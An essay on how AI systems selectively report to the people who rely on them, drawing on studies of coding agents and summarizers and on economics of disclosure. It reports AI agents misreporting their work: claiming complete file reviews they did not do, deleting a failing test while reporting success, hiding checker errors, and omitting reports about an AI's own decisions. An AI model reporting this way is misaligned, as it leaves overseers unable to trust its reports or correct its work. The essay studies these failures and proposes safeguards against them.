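# Safeguards against selective reporting to principals by AI systems

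## What selective reporting is and why principals depend on it

Selective reporting by an AI system is a pattern of omissions in its reports that shifts the reader's beliefs or decisions in some direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Every sentence in such a report can be true. The problem grows as people delegate more of their reading to AI. Birchall (2026), in *Hachette’s CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a ‘worse C-suite’*, cites a survey in which 68% of business leaders in the United States and Britain said they use AI to summarize documents, and adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has AI agents go through his email and brief him before meetings. David Meadvin, a former Senate speechwriter, remarks in the same article that junior staff have been summarizing the news for their bosses "since the beginning of time". Organization theorists were already writing about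 this kind of dependence in the 1950s, and their work explains much of what happens when software does the summarizing.

### The terms

The *principal* is the person or body, such as a chief executive or a minister, that an AI system acts for and that makes decisions based on its reports. The *reporter* is the AI system that chooses what the principal hears about. Its *source pool* is everything it could have drawn on for a given report, and the *selection rule* is whatever actually determines which items from the pool the report includes. That rule may include an instruction such as "include all serious incidents", but it also includes how the system interprets "serious", even if nobody has written that down.

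A *material item* is one that could change the principal's decision if the principal knew of it. An *omission* is a material item in the source pool that the report does not convey. Leaving out 900 trivial items is therefore not an omission, and neither is leaving out an event that nobody recorded, since it never entered the pool. A material item still counts as omitted if the report mentions only "some minor issues" and the principal can't tell from that what the item is. A *commission error* is a false or distorted statement in the report.

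*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of AI agent failures described by users, includes a typical commission error in which an agent told its user that it had finished a job across 15 files, but the user later found that it had never properly updated one of them. In 679 of the taxonomy's cases, 10.3% of the total, an agent misrepresented its own actions. A user can catch this error by opening the file. If the agent had listed the 14 finished files and never mentioned the last one, its report would have contained no false statement to catch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that in most incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap.

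Research on deception has begun to score false statements separately from selective reporting. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a grading model to judge whether an agent that has secretly done something wrong makes any materially false statement in a conversation with a user. Mere omission, hedging or refusal does not count. A separate grading prompt asks whether the agent offered innocent explanations as the main story, even if it admitted the act at some point. Both prompts depend on the experimenters' description of the hidden wrongdoing, which a principal reading a report does not have.

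### Why checking the sentences is not enough

Suppose three of a hospital group's seven hospitals missed their infection targets. A briefing to the group's board names the four that met them, gives the correct figures and leaves out the other three. A fact-checker who compared every sentence with its source would find no errors, but the board would think the group had done better than it did.

Checking more carefully would not help the fact-checker. Suppose the report rests on a set C of items from the source pool S, and the fact-checker compares each sentence with the items in C. Two different pools could both contain C, one in which the remaining items are harmless and another in which they include the three missed targets. The reporter could write the same report from either pool, and a perfect check would give the same result both times because it covers only C. Telling the pools apart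 requires information about S that C does not contain, or information about the rule used to select C. Software that tests each claim against its cited source has the same limit.

### Three causes

The simplest cause of selective reporting is compression. A one-page report on a large pool of items has to omit nearly all of them, and a reporter trying to give a fair picture of the whole will mostly describe what is common. Material items are often rare, so they are easily left out. An average can hide them in the same way. If one ward out of 50 has 50 incidents and the rest have none, the average is one incident per ward, although no ward has exactly one.

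People drop important information too, even when they are paid to pass it on. In *Lost in Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) ran experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some heard short spoken forecasts about home prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, then recorded voice messages passing them on. The better a message reproduced the original's effect on listeners' beliefs, the more its speaker earned. The experimenters varied both what each forecast predicted and how reliable it sounded. Listeners who heard the retold versions were 34% less sensitive to the prediction than those who heard the originals, and 91% less sensitive to its reliability, so they gave less reliable forecasts almost as much weight as more reliable ones. Nearly all the retellings included the prediction, but only a third mentioned reliability.

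On average, the speakers rated reliability as important as the prediction, and they could recall it when asked afterwards, but it had not come to mind while they were talking. Paying them explicitly and equally for both kinds of information still left losses of about 30% for the prediction and 70% for reliability. The difference disappeared only when the experimenters also put prominent reminders in front of the speakers as they recorded. Because the losses came from human memory under the strain of speaking, we can infer little from the percentages about a language model that has the documents in its input. But the result shows that a capable reporter with good incentives can lose a whole category of information that it considers important.

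Training can also reward pleasing reports. Developers commonly tune language models on ratings of their output from people or other models. A rater who sees the report but not the source pool cannot mark it down for omissions, but may well mark it down for being alarming, cluttered or hard to follow. If that happens often enough, training will favor reports that satisfy raters who do not know what was left out, even though no one intended this.

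Human subordinates are also tempted to report selectively. *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986) includes a chapter, written with Richard Daft, that reviews decades of research on how messages change as they travel through organizations. Some of this research concerns self-interest. For example, the political economist Anthony Downs concluded that officials exaggerate the data favorable to themselves and play down the rest. Other findings look more like kindness. In a 1970 experiment by Rosen and Tesser, people altered messages to avoid distressing the receiver even when the experimenters had controlled for any punishment and for any contact between sender and receiver.

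The remaining cause is strategic concealment, in which the reporter omits an item because of what the principal would do on learning it, such as reversing one of the system's decisions or taking a task away from it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* tests for one form of this, misdirection, in which the system emphasizes an innocent explanation and plays down or omits the hidden act. Unlike the other causes, strategic concealment gives the system a reason to learn what is checked and put its omissions elsewhere. A system that drops rare items while compressing, by contrast, will probably keep dropping them whether or not anyone looks, so a check can find the pattern.

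A system that is trying to help can still compress its reports or lean toward pleasing ones. It compresses because the principal asked for brevity, among other things. If it learned from ratings what a good report looks like, it may also leave out bad news while trying to write one. Huber likewise says that the distortions by people in his review may be conscious or unconscious, well-intended or malicious. So a principal with excellent grounds for trusting a system's intentions still has a reason to want safeguards, and an omission alone doesn't show that the system lied.

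### The same dependence among people

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) calls the underlying process *uncertainty absorption*, in which someone draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusions instead of the evidence. For example, an engineer might spend two days inspecting a bridge and report only that it is "safe". Whoever receives the report sees neither the measurements nor the engineer's doubts, and has little to judge it by except confidence in the engineer. The person who turns the evidence into a conclusion therefore gains influence, whatever their formal position.

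Organizations deliberately filter and condense messages to avoid overload. Huber describes two ways of doing this. Routing sends each message only to the few units that need it, and summarizing replaces long reports with recommendations or conclusions. Both leave some discretion to the people handling the messages, which allows distortion. Huber also noted that researchers had studied distortion at length but had hardly studied successful summarizing, so the older literature may make summaries look worse than they are.

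*Hierarchical Reporting, Aggregation, and Information Cascades* (2006) argues that when lower tiers forward an overall recommendation without the details, the people above them become less certain and so more willing to use their own judgment instead of automatically approving the recommendation. Leaving out details is therefore useful when the people above have views of their own to bring, but much less useful for a principal whose knowledge of the matter comes almost entirely from the reporter.

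*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from a single office to whole societies, arguing that people could keep their formal authority while losing the understanding they need to use it. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the law already is. Oversight boards might remain but struggle to exercise real control, since reviewing an AI system's decision could itself require more AI analysis. This can happen without any system rebelling, even while each follows its local instructions, because companies and states that keep people closely involved are outcompeted by those that do not. The argument is about incentives, and the paper leaves measuring the loss to future work. Selective reporting is one way the loss could come about, since principals can only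 exercise authority over matters they are told about.

### A hospital group's weekly briefing

In an invented example, the chief executive of a hospital group has ten minutes a week for a one-page briefing, which an AI system writes from that week's 1,000 incident reports. Reading them all at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours, far beyond the chief executive's *attention budget*, the time a principal can spend reading and checking a report. Twenty of the incident reports are material. The briefing reflects 50 reports and conveys 14 of the material ones. The AI system also makes scheduling decisions for the hospitals, and 25 of the reports concern those decisions. It leaves out all 25, including five that are material.

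| Incident reports | Total | Reflected in the briefing | Material | Material and conveyed | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the AI's own scheduling decisions | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About everything else | 975 | 50 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The briefing does fairly well overall, conveying 70% of the material reports on a single page. It includes 14 of the 15 reports that aren't about scheduling but none of the five that are. Those five are the ones that matter if the chief executive is deciding whether to let the system schedule more of the hospitals' work.

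The absence of scheduling reports would not prove much by itself, because someone who picked 50 of the 1,000 reports at random would miss all 25 scheduling reports about 27% of the time. The concentration of the omissions is much harder to attribute to chance. If six omissions fell at random among the 20 material reports, they would include all five scheduling ones about once in 2,600 tries. But the chief executive cannot calculate this without knowing which reports are material, and they were relying on the briefing to tell them. Even the pattern would not reveal the cause. The briefing would look the same whether the system dropped scheduling complaints because they resembled routine grumbling, had learned that readers prefer briefings without software problems, or was protecting its own decisions.

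Several safeguards could narrow the gap. The reporter can disclose its selection criteria, so that the chief executive knows which kinds of incident the briefing leaves out by design. *Drill-down* lets the chief executive open the incident reports behind a line in the briefing. The hospital group can give the same 1,000 reports to several summarizers working independently and compare their selections. Two AI systems can argue opposing cases, one that the scheduling works well and the other that it puts patients at risk. Where they disagree, a structured procedure can narrow the dispute until it depends on one report that the chief executive has time to read. Another AI system can search the source pool for material items that the briefing omits. A member of staff can also read a random sample of the 950 reports that the briefing left out.

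## What AI reports have been found to leave out

Researchers usually catch omissions by comparing an AI system's report with a record of what the system did or saw. The system may have left out a material item because it was unable to find or recognize it (incapacity), because it could have found the item but skipped the work (which would be carelessness in a person), or because it had the item and deliberately withheld it (concealment). Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the report, such as whether the item ever reached the system, whether the system recognizes the item when given nothing else to read, and whether the system stops omitting the item once it no longer reflects on the system's own work.

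### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs in which an agent must review a collection of files and report on them. Two of the jobs are turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief and vetting a batch of mathematical proofs before sign-off. The three code jobs are a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

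Each run produced a transcript of every command the agent issued and its output. For each file, the researchers listed the lines that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if any of those lines appeared in the transcript, so an agent could get credit for a long file after seeing one line in a search result. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. All the files for a job fit within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so length doesn't explain the untouched files. The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's final report and the list of touched files, and had it sort the incomplete reviews by what the agent had told the user. Each model named below did 100 reviews.

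| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Kept silent about it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

If we count both silence and false claims as misleading, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the user, with individual models ranging from 59% (Opus 5) to 96% (GPT-5.6-luna). Every misleading report from Opus 5 contained an explicit false claim, which anyone with the transcript could refute. But 54 of the 62 misleading reports from Grok-4.6 contained no claim of completeness to refute. The instructions had asked every agent to explain how it scoped its review, so the silent reports left out something the user had requested.

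The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each job and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to spot each one. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Those that kept silent about a gap missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that someone still had to look at the rest.

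Few of these omissions happened because the model was unable to find the defect. Before the experiment, the researchers confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report every defect. During the runs, agents that had seen all the evidence for a defect reported it 83.2% of the time, against 1.8% for agents that had not. These rates imply that in about four out of five misses, the agent had not seen all the evidence. Most omissions therefore arose during reading, and the agent could have prevented them by opening more files. In the remaining fifth, the agent had seen all the evidence but still didn't report the defect. It may have failed to connect lines from different files or may have judged the defect unimportant, and we can't tell which from the figures.

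The false claims of completeness need a separate explanation because the agents' own transcripts contradicted them, and nobody had instructed or pressured the agents to hide anything. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded reports for looking complete, or that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported and never had to learn to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done. OpenAI attributed similar false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

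### Adding more readers

An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which read the files and report back. The main agent is then a principal of sorts, because it relies on reports about files it hasn't opened. To test the effect of delegation, the researchers ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

Requiring subagents increased the share of reviews that touched every file, though the increase wasn't clear for GPT-5.6-terra. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. This may be partly because a main agent passes on what its subagents tell it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes a statement in Anthropic's documentation that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents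 to users without verifying them". This is another case of March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, here between AI agents. A principal who adds more AI readers may get a report that draws on more of the sources, but shouldn't expect it to be more honest about what was left unread.

These rates come from demanding jobs. The researchers enlarged the file collections and scattered the evidence because simpler versions did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model family look worse.

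The problem is less common on smaller jobs. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and software six short programming scenarios, three times each, and compared each final message with the agent's log of commands. He looked for agents that claimed tests had passed without running any, deleted or overwrote something without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing in the final message. Most combinations never did any of these. Google's Gemini CLI did so in five of its 18 runs, and Claude Code in two.

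Parikh found much larger differences when the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code in none. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies when it ran inside Gemini CLI and in all six when it ran inside another program, OpenCode. Because the same model sometimes mentioned the contradiction in Gemini CLI, its silence looks more like deference to the user than incapacity, although six replies are very few to go on. The difference between the two programs also means that a principal can't judge a reporter by its model alone.

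### Reports on real programming work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens outside test jobs, when people are doing their own work. They randomly chose sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents, and compared the claims in one report from each session with the conversation and command records up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the records could support, and 100 of those contained more than one.

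Yang and colleagues separately analyzed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often alongside real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the request the user cared about was still blocked. Another reported that the new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version.

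In a third case, the agent ran a code checker but filtered the output to show only the line counting the checked files. It then reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error. The filter kept the agent from seeing any errors the checker might have listed. Because this selection happened before the agent wrote its report, even an honest account of what it saw would have left the principal misinformed.

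Once a user objected, sorting out the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures cover only the claims that somebody noticed. The sample is also poorly suited to studying concealment, because Yang and colleagues included a case only if the agent admitted its mistake.

They also built a detector, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that looks for the kinds of claim they had cataloged. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to find them. But the detector checks only what a report claims, so, like any check of a report's sentences, it cannot find what the report leaves out.

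In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and her colleagues at the research organization Transluce used a language model to judge about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own programming work for "overselling", which means making the work look more complete or better tested than it was. They counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, a much higher threshold than Yang and colleagues used. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The 1.8% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' 37%, because a wrong count of files is enough to make a report unfaithful but would rarely be severe. A principal planning how much to check needs both numbers, because small inaccuracies are routine, while serious ones are rare enough that someone who reads a few dozen reports may never see one.

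One of Zhang's cases comes closer to concealment than anything in OverclaimBench. An agent was updating a set of software tests. In its private reasoning, it noted that it had removed a failing test and that most of the core functionality remained intact. Its report to the user included the line "Integration Tests Converted", with a check mark and a count of 16 converted tests, but didn't mention the deletion. The agent knew about the deletion when it wrote the report, so inability doesn't explain the omission. Its motive is less clear, because the agent may have been persuading itself that the deletion was too minor to mention. An experimenter could test this by having the user ask for the deletion. If the agent then reported it readily, brevity would be a weak explanation for the earlier omission.

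Developers have also begun to publish their own cases. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports on concerning behavior by its models alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, described the six reports as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### Withholding by choice

Studying motive directly requires controlling what the reporter stands to gain. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, did this with a simulated trading firm in which a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played a founder, a manager and two traders. In each of ten rounds, each trader received a private hint about the market, correct 70% of the time, and chose whether to share it with the other trader. Both then traded and reported their positions to the manager, who could not see their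 actual positions. The founder put varying amounts of pressure on the manager. At the extreme, the founder announced that the last-placed trader would lose capital every round.

The researchers ran the firm under two sets of rules. Under the first, the traders' budgets depended on what they actually did, so a false report gained them nothing. Under the second, the manager divided the capital according to what the traders reported, so a false report might gain them more of it. Lying was rare under both, with traders misreporting their positions in 23 of 1,200 decisions under the first rules and only four of 1,200 under the second.

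Withholding was somewhat more common. Under the first rules, traders withheld a useful hint in 1.7% of decisions without pressure and 6.1% with it. The rate was 10.4% at the mildest level of pressure and 2.5% at the second harshest, so it did not rise steadily with pressure. Under the second rules, the rate was 3.3% without pressure and 4.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

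These traders had the hint and chose not to share it, so neither inability nor carelessness explains the omission. They often stated the decision explicitly in their private notes, in phrases such as "will not". But their instructions said the firm would evaluate them on their own profit, budget and rank, which gave them a reason to keep a good hint. They also withheld it from a rival, not their manager, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the model intended to conceal anything. The experiment tested only one model, from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how current systems treat their principals. Its design is more useful than its numbers, because the truth is known in the simulation and the experimenters can change the incentives without changing the market.

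In the simulation, when the founder's directives attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the two traders' capital grew from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2.0, although one level of pressure produced much of the increase. The manager explicitly threatened to take capital away in only 0.3% of its messages. A founder who scanned the messages for threats could have missed how unequal the division had become, and would have done better to check the allocations too.

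### A summary without the main event

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked AI systems to summarize short animated videos in which a car hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) gives the details. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both summarized each of two nearly identical videos five times, using a prompt that asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that were not in the video.

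The most likely explanation is that the systems did not register what happened in the video, and the details they invented also suggest this. Compression can't be the cause, since 300 words is ample room to mention one collision, and neither system had an interest to protect by omitting it. Asking the systems directly whether the car hit anyone would help to test this explanation. If a system answered yes, it would have seen the collision and left it out, which would be a failure of selection. The twenty summaries cover only two clips and come from two models, one of them a small model from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often AI summaries in general miss the main event.

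The researchers then tested how a faulty summary affects people who saw the event themselves. They showed 331 participants one of the clips and, a day or two later, gave them a written summary that was either accurate or misleading. When asked whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign, those who had read an accurate summary answered correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), it made no difference whether participants believed an AI system or a person had written the summary.

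As SmarterArticles points out, the researchers made the misleading summaries in this test by editing AI-written ones to swap one road sign for the other. These were not the summaries that had dropped the collision, so the experiment measured the effect of a false detail and doesn't tell us whether people forget an event because a summary leaves it out. It does undermine one informal safeguard, an executive's own memory of a meeting. An executive who was there may feel able to catch mistakes in the AI's account, but reading the account can change what they remember.

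### From code reviews to briefings

None of these studies follows an executive, a minister or a board that relies on AI briefings. Nearly all concern programming or short summaries. Medicine is a partial exception, since researchers have also examined what AI-written clinical notes leave out. Programming is convenient to study because agents leave detailed logs, which can show whether a claim such as "the tests pass" is true, provided the agent cannot alter them. Before checking a briefing for omissions, someone has to decide which items are material.

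The programming results may understate the problem for such principals. A developer often finds out quickly that a report was wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, and the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. A hospital board that is never told about three missed infection targets has no comparably quick way to find out. A week of incident reports also looks more like OverclaimBench's long, scattered file collections than like Parikh's small projects, and the long collections are where agents skipped files without saying so.

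The code-review agents in OverclaimBench were instructed to cover every file, whereas readers expect a one-page briefing to leave most things out. The share of files the agents skipped therefore can't be used to estimate the share of material items a briefing would omit.

The studies also leave open whether AI systems are more likely to omit items that reflect badly on themselves. In the hospital example, the briefing left out every report about the AI's own scheduling decisions. To test for this bias, an experimenter could give a system the same 1,000 incident reports twice, telling it once that its own software had done the scheduling and once that a human office had. If the system included the scheduling complaints only when it was told that the human office was responsible, incapacity or carelessness would be unlikely to explain the omission.

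## Disclosing the selection criteria, and what silence then tells the principal

If the chief executive knew that the weekly briefing leaves out every report about the AI system's own scheduling, they could ask someone else for those 25 reports. With the selection criteria disclosed, the principal can see what kinds of item are missing, though the items themselves are still left out. They can then decide whether to get those items and judge what the briefing's silence on a subject means. A line such as "this briefing covers the week's most serious incidents" is too vague for them to do either.

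### What a useful disclosure contains

Medical researchers already have a good format. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and its authors usually publish a flow diagram, laid out according to a reporting guideline called PRISMA. The diagram shows how many records the searches found, how many the reviewers rejected at each stage and why, and how many studies remained. A briefing can do the same by stating the source pool, the inclusion rule, the count at each stage and the categories it dropped. For the hospital briefing, an honest version might look like this:

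| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All incident reports filed this week | | 1,000 |
| About the AI system's own scheduling decisions | 25 | 975 |
| No harm to a patient or member of staff | 700 | 275 |
| Minor harm, and the ward has closed the case | 225 | 50 |

The row about scheduling is the one the chief executive needs, and the counts make it harder to hide. If the reporter deleted that row, the remaining removals would account for only 925 of the 950 missing reports, leaving 25 unexplained. This check works only if the total number of reports comes from a source other than the reporter, such as the incident database's own counter. Otherwise, the reporter could give the total as 975, and the numbers would add up.

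Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a sender with a large data set who can drop observations but cannot invent them, and a reader who doesn't know how many there were originally. The sender does best by dropping observations until the rest resembles a complete data set from a better situation. Suppose a surgical unit did 120 operations, of which 30 had complications. By dropping 20 of those 30, it can present 100 operations with a complication rate of 10% instead of 25%. Nothing in the 100 records shows that any are missing, but a reader who knows there were 120 operations can see that 20 are. In Gao's model, the less uncertain the reader is about the amount of data, the less the sender can gain by dropping observations.

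### Rules set beforehand and explanations given afterwards

A principal can write the inclusion rule before the reporter sees the week's documents, or ask the reporter afterwards why it chose what it did. The rule and the explanation may read alike, but only a rule written beforehand gives the principal something to compare the report with.

Clinical trials show why selection criteria should be disclosed before the results are known. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A paper that reports only that outcome can be accurate in every sentence. Researchers are therefore expected to register their outcomes before the trial begins, so that readers can check whether the published outcomes are the planned ones. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues in the COMPare project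 at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, they judged that 58 needed a correction because the papers had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Registration did not prevent these changes, but outsiders could find them by comparing the papers with the planned outcomes.

A dated instruction can serve the same purpose for a briefing. The chief executive might write, "Report every incident in which a patient needed extra treatment, and every complaint about scheduling, whatever its cause." No such rule will anticipate everything, and a reporter that follows it rigidly could leave out the first case of a new kind of problem. Trial registries let researchers amend their plans publicly, with a date. A principal can likewise let the reporter depart from the rule as long as it lists each departure.

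Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence because a reporter can find one for almost any selection. It could describe the missing scheduling complaints as unverified, repetitive or minor, and each description might be partly true. The agents in OverclaimBench were supposed to explain how they had scoped their reviews, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. So where possible, the counts in a disclosure should come from the logs of the software that feeds documents to the model, not from the model's own account.

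### What silence means under a known rule

Before the briefing arrives, an incident report picked at random has a 2% chance of being material (20 in 1,000). If the briefing omits it, the chance falls to about 0.6% (6 in 950). Bayes' rule shows where the reassurance comes from:

P(material | omitted) = P(material) × P(omitted | material) ÷ P(omitted) = 0.02 × 0.30 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.006

The reporter omits 95% of all reports but only 30% of the material ones, so an omitted report is less likely than average to be material. If it omitted material reports at the same rate as the others, the chief executive could learn nothing from its silence about whether a report was material.

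That is the situation with the 25 reports about the AI system's own decisions. The briefing omits all of them, material or not, so the chance that any one is material stays at 20% (5 in 25). Among the other 975 reports, silence lowers the chance from 1.5% to 0.1% (1 in 925). A chief executive who doesn't know the rule can only apply the average of 0.6% to every omitted report, which understates the risk in the 25 reports more than thirtyfold.

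Disclosing the exclusion corrects this mistake, though it doesn't supply the 20%. The chief executive learns that silence about scheduling is uninformative, and so keeps whatever view they had before. For them to learn more, somebody has to read the reports. At a minute each, the 25 would take two and a half weeks of the chief executive's attention budget, but an assistant could read them in under half an hour.

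### Treating silence as the worst news

The discussion so far has assumed that the selection rule doesn't depend on the principal's conclusions, but some reporters choose what to mention based on how they expect the principal to react. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument, now called *unraveling*, that a skeptical reader can make such a reporter disclose everything.

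Suppose a department's performance is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The reporter knows the number and can show it or stay silent, but cannot lie. It wants the principal's estimate to be as high as possible, while the principal wants an accurate estimate.

1. If reporters always stayed silent, the principal's best estimate would be the average, 3. A reporter with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it.
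2. Once they do, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A reporter with a 3 now does better by showing it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a reporter with a 2 shows it as well.
4. Only a 1 is left. The principal can treat silence as the worst possible news and will be right.

This argument requires the principal to follow the reasoning to the end and the reporter to expect this. The principal must also know that the reporter has the number, and the act of showing it must not burden the reporter. If these conditions held in practice, a principal known for assuming the worst about withheld numbers would not need inspectors.

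### Readers trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play this game for 45 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Players acting as reporters showed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s about 80% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11%. When players received no feedback between rounds, readers who were not shown the number guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.7 to 1.8. Reporters therefore gained by hiding a 2, and they seemed to know this, since their estimates of the readers' guesses were accurate on average. Raising the stakes tenfold did not noticeably improve the readers' performance.

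Professional readers make a similar mistake. Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, sent 12,301 applications from 22 fictional graduates to employers advertising on a British job site. British degrees come in four main classes, from a first down to a third. Each graduate had five otherwise identical CVs, four stating different classes and one stating none. If employers reasoned as the theory predicts, they would treat an unstated class as a third.

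| Degree class on the CV | Positive responses |
|---|---|
| First | 15.0% |
| Upper second | 13.1% |
| Not stated | 12.6% |
| Lower second | 11.3% |
| Third | 10.3% |

Employers treated an unstated degree class like a middling one, so a graduate with a third did better by leaving it out. Lane and Zhou concluded that screening software had not produced this result. But in a field experiment with hundreds of recruiters, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) found that recruiters drew negative inferences about candidates who did not disclose their salaries. The two results are compatible, because an employer can mark a candidate down for silence without assuming the worst.

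Talking it over doesn't seem to help. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, let pairs of readers chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another version, they replaced the abstract numbers with restaurant hygiene ratings. Neither change made the readers significantly more skeptical.

In one version of their experiment, Jin and colleagues told players the true number after every round, and this feedback improved readers' guesses. In the last 15 rounds, readers guessed 1.50 on average when the reporter stayed silent, and the true average was 1.46. In otherwise identical sessions without feedback, they guessed 2.09 against a true average of 1.67. Showing players the disclosure rates helped much less. After the 45 rounds, the experimenters showed many players how often reporters in their session had disclosed and hidden each number, which was enough to work out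 the average hidden number. Over five more rounds, guesses after silence did not improve significantly and, if anything, rose.

This result suggests that disclosing only inclusion rates may not be enough, since readers had the figures and did not draw the conclusion. It may be better to state the conclusion outright, for example, "This briefing never covers scheduling, so its silence on scheduling is not reassuring", although the experiment did not test that. The feedback that worked in the laboratory is also hard to get in an office. The chief executive would need to find out every week what the omitted reports contained, so someone would have to read at least a sample of them.

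### When the reporter may not have the item

Even a perfect reasoner can't always treat silence as the worst news. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops early if the reporter might not have the information. Suppose that in the game above there is a 50% chance that the reporter never received a number, and that reporters who have a 1 or a 2 hide it. On average, 100 games will then produce 50 silences from reporters with no number, where the expected number is 3, and 20 from reporters hiding an average of 1.5. The principal's best estimate after silence is therefore about 2.6. Since that is more than 2, a reporter with a 2 benefits from hiding it, and the principal can't prevent this by reasoning better.

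AI systems that report to a principal often lack the information they leave out. An agent that skipped a file does not have the file's contents, and a video summarizer may never have registered a collision in the footage. Stating the pool of sources helps, but a log of which items reached the model helps more, because it lets the principal distinguish a system that looked and found nothing from one that never looked. Silence is evidence that there was nothing to find only if the system looked.

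### When the report is short

A one-page briefing also leaves out good news. Of the 950 reports missing from the hospital briefing, 944 are immaterial, and a chief executive who assumed the worst about every omission would infer 950 disasters a week. Unraveling depends on silence being a choice, but a one-page briefing omits most reports because they don't fit.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied what happens when senders can show only a limited amount of evidence. Each sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with lettered balls drawn from it. A ball from a red urn was an A 45% of the time, and a ball from a yellow urn 10% of the time. The sender could show a reader only one ball, or up to three in other sessions, and earned more when the reader thought the urn was more likely to be red. The number of balls drawn was either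 the maximum the sender could show, 10, or 50.

When senders had room to show everything, they showed only about two-thirds of the balls. With a pool of 10 or 50, selection almost entirely replaced concealment, as senders used 95% to 100% of the available space and filled it with their best balls. A rule requiring them to use all their space would therefore have changed little.

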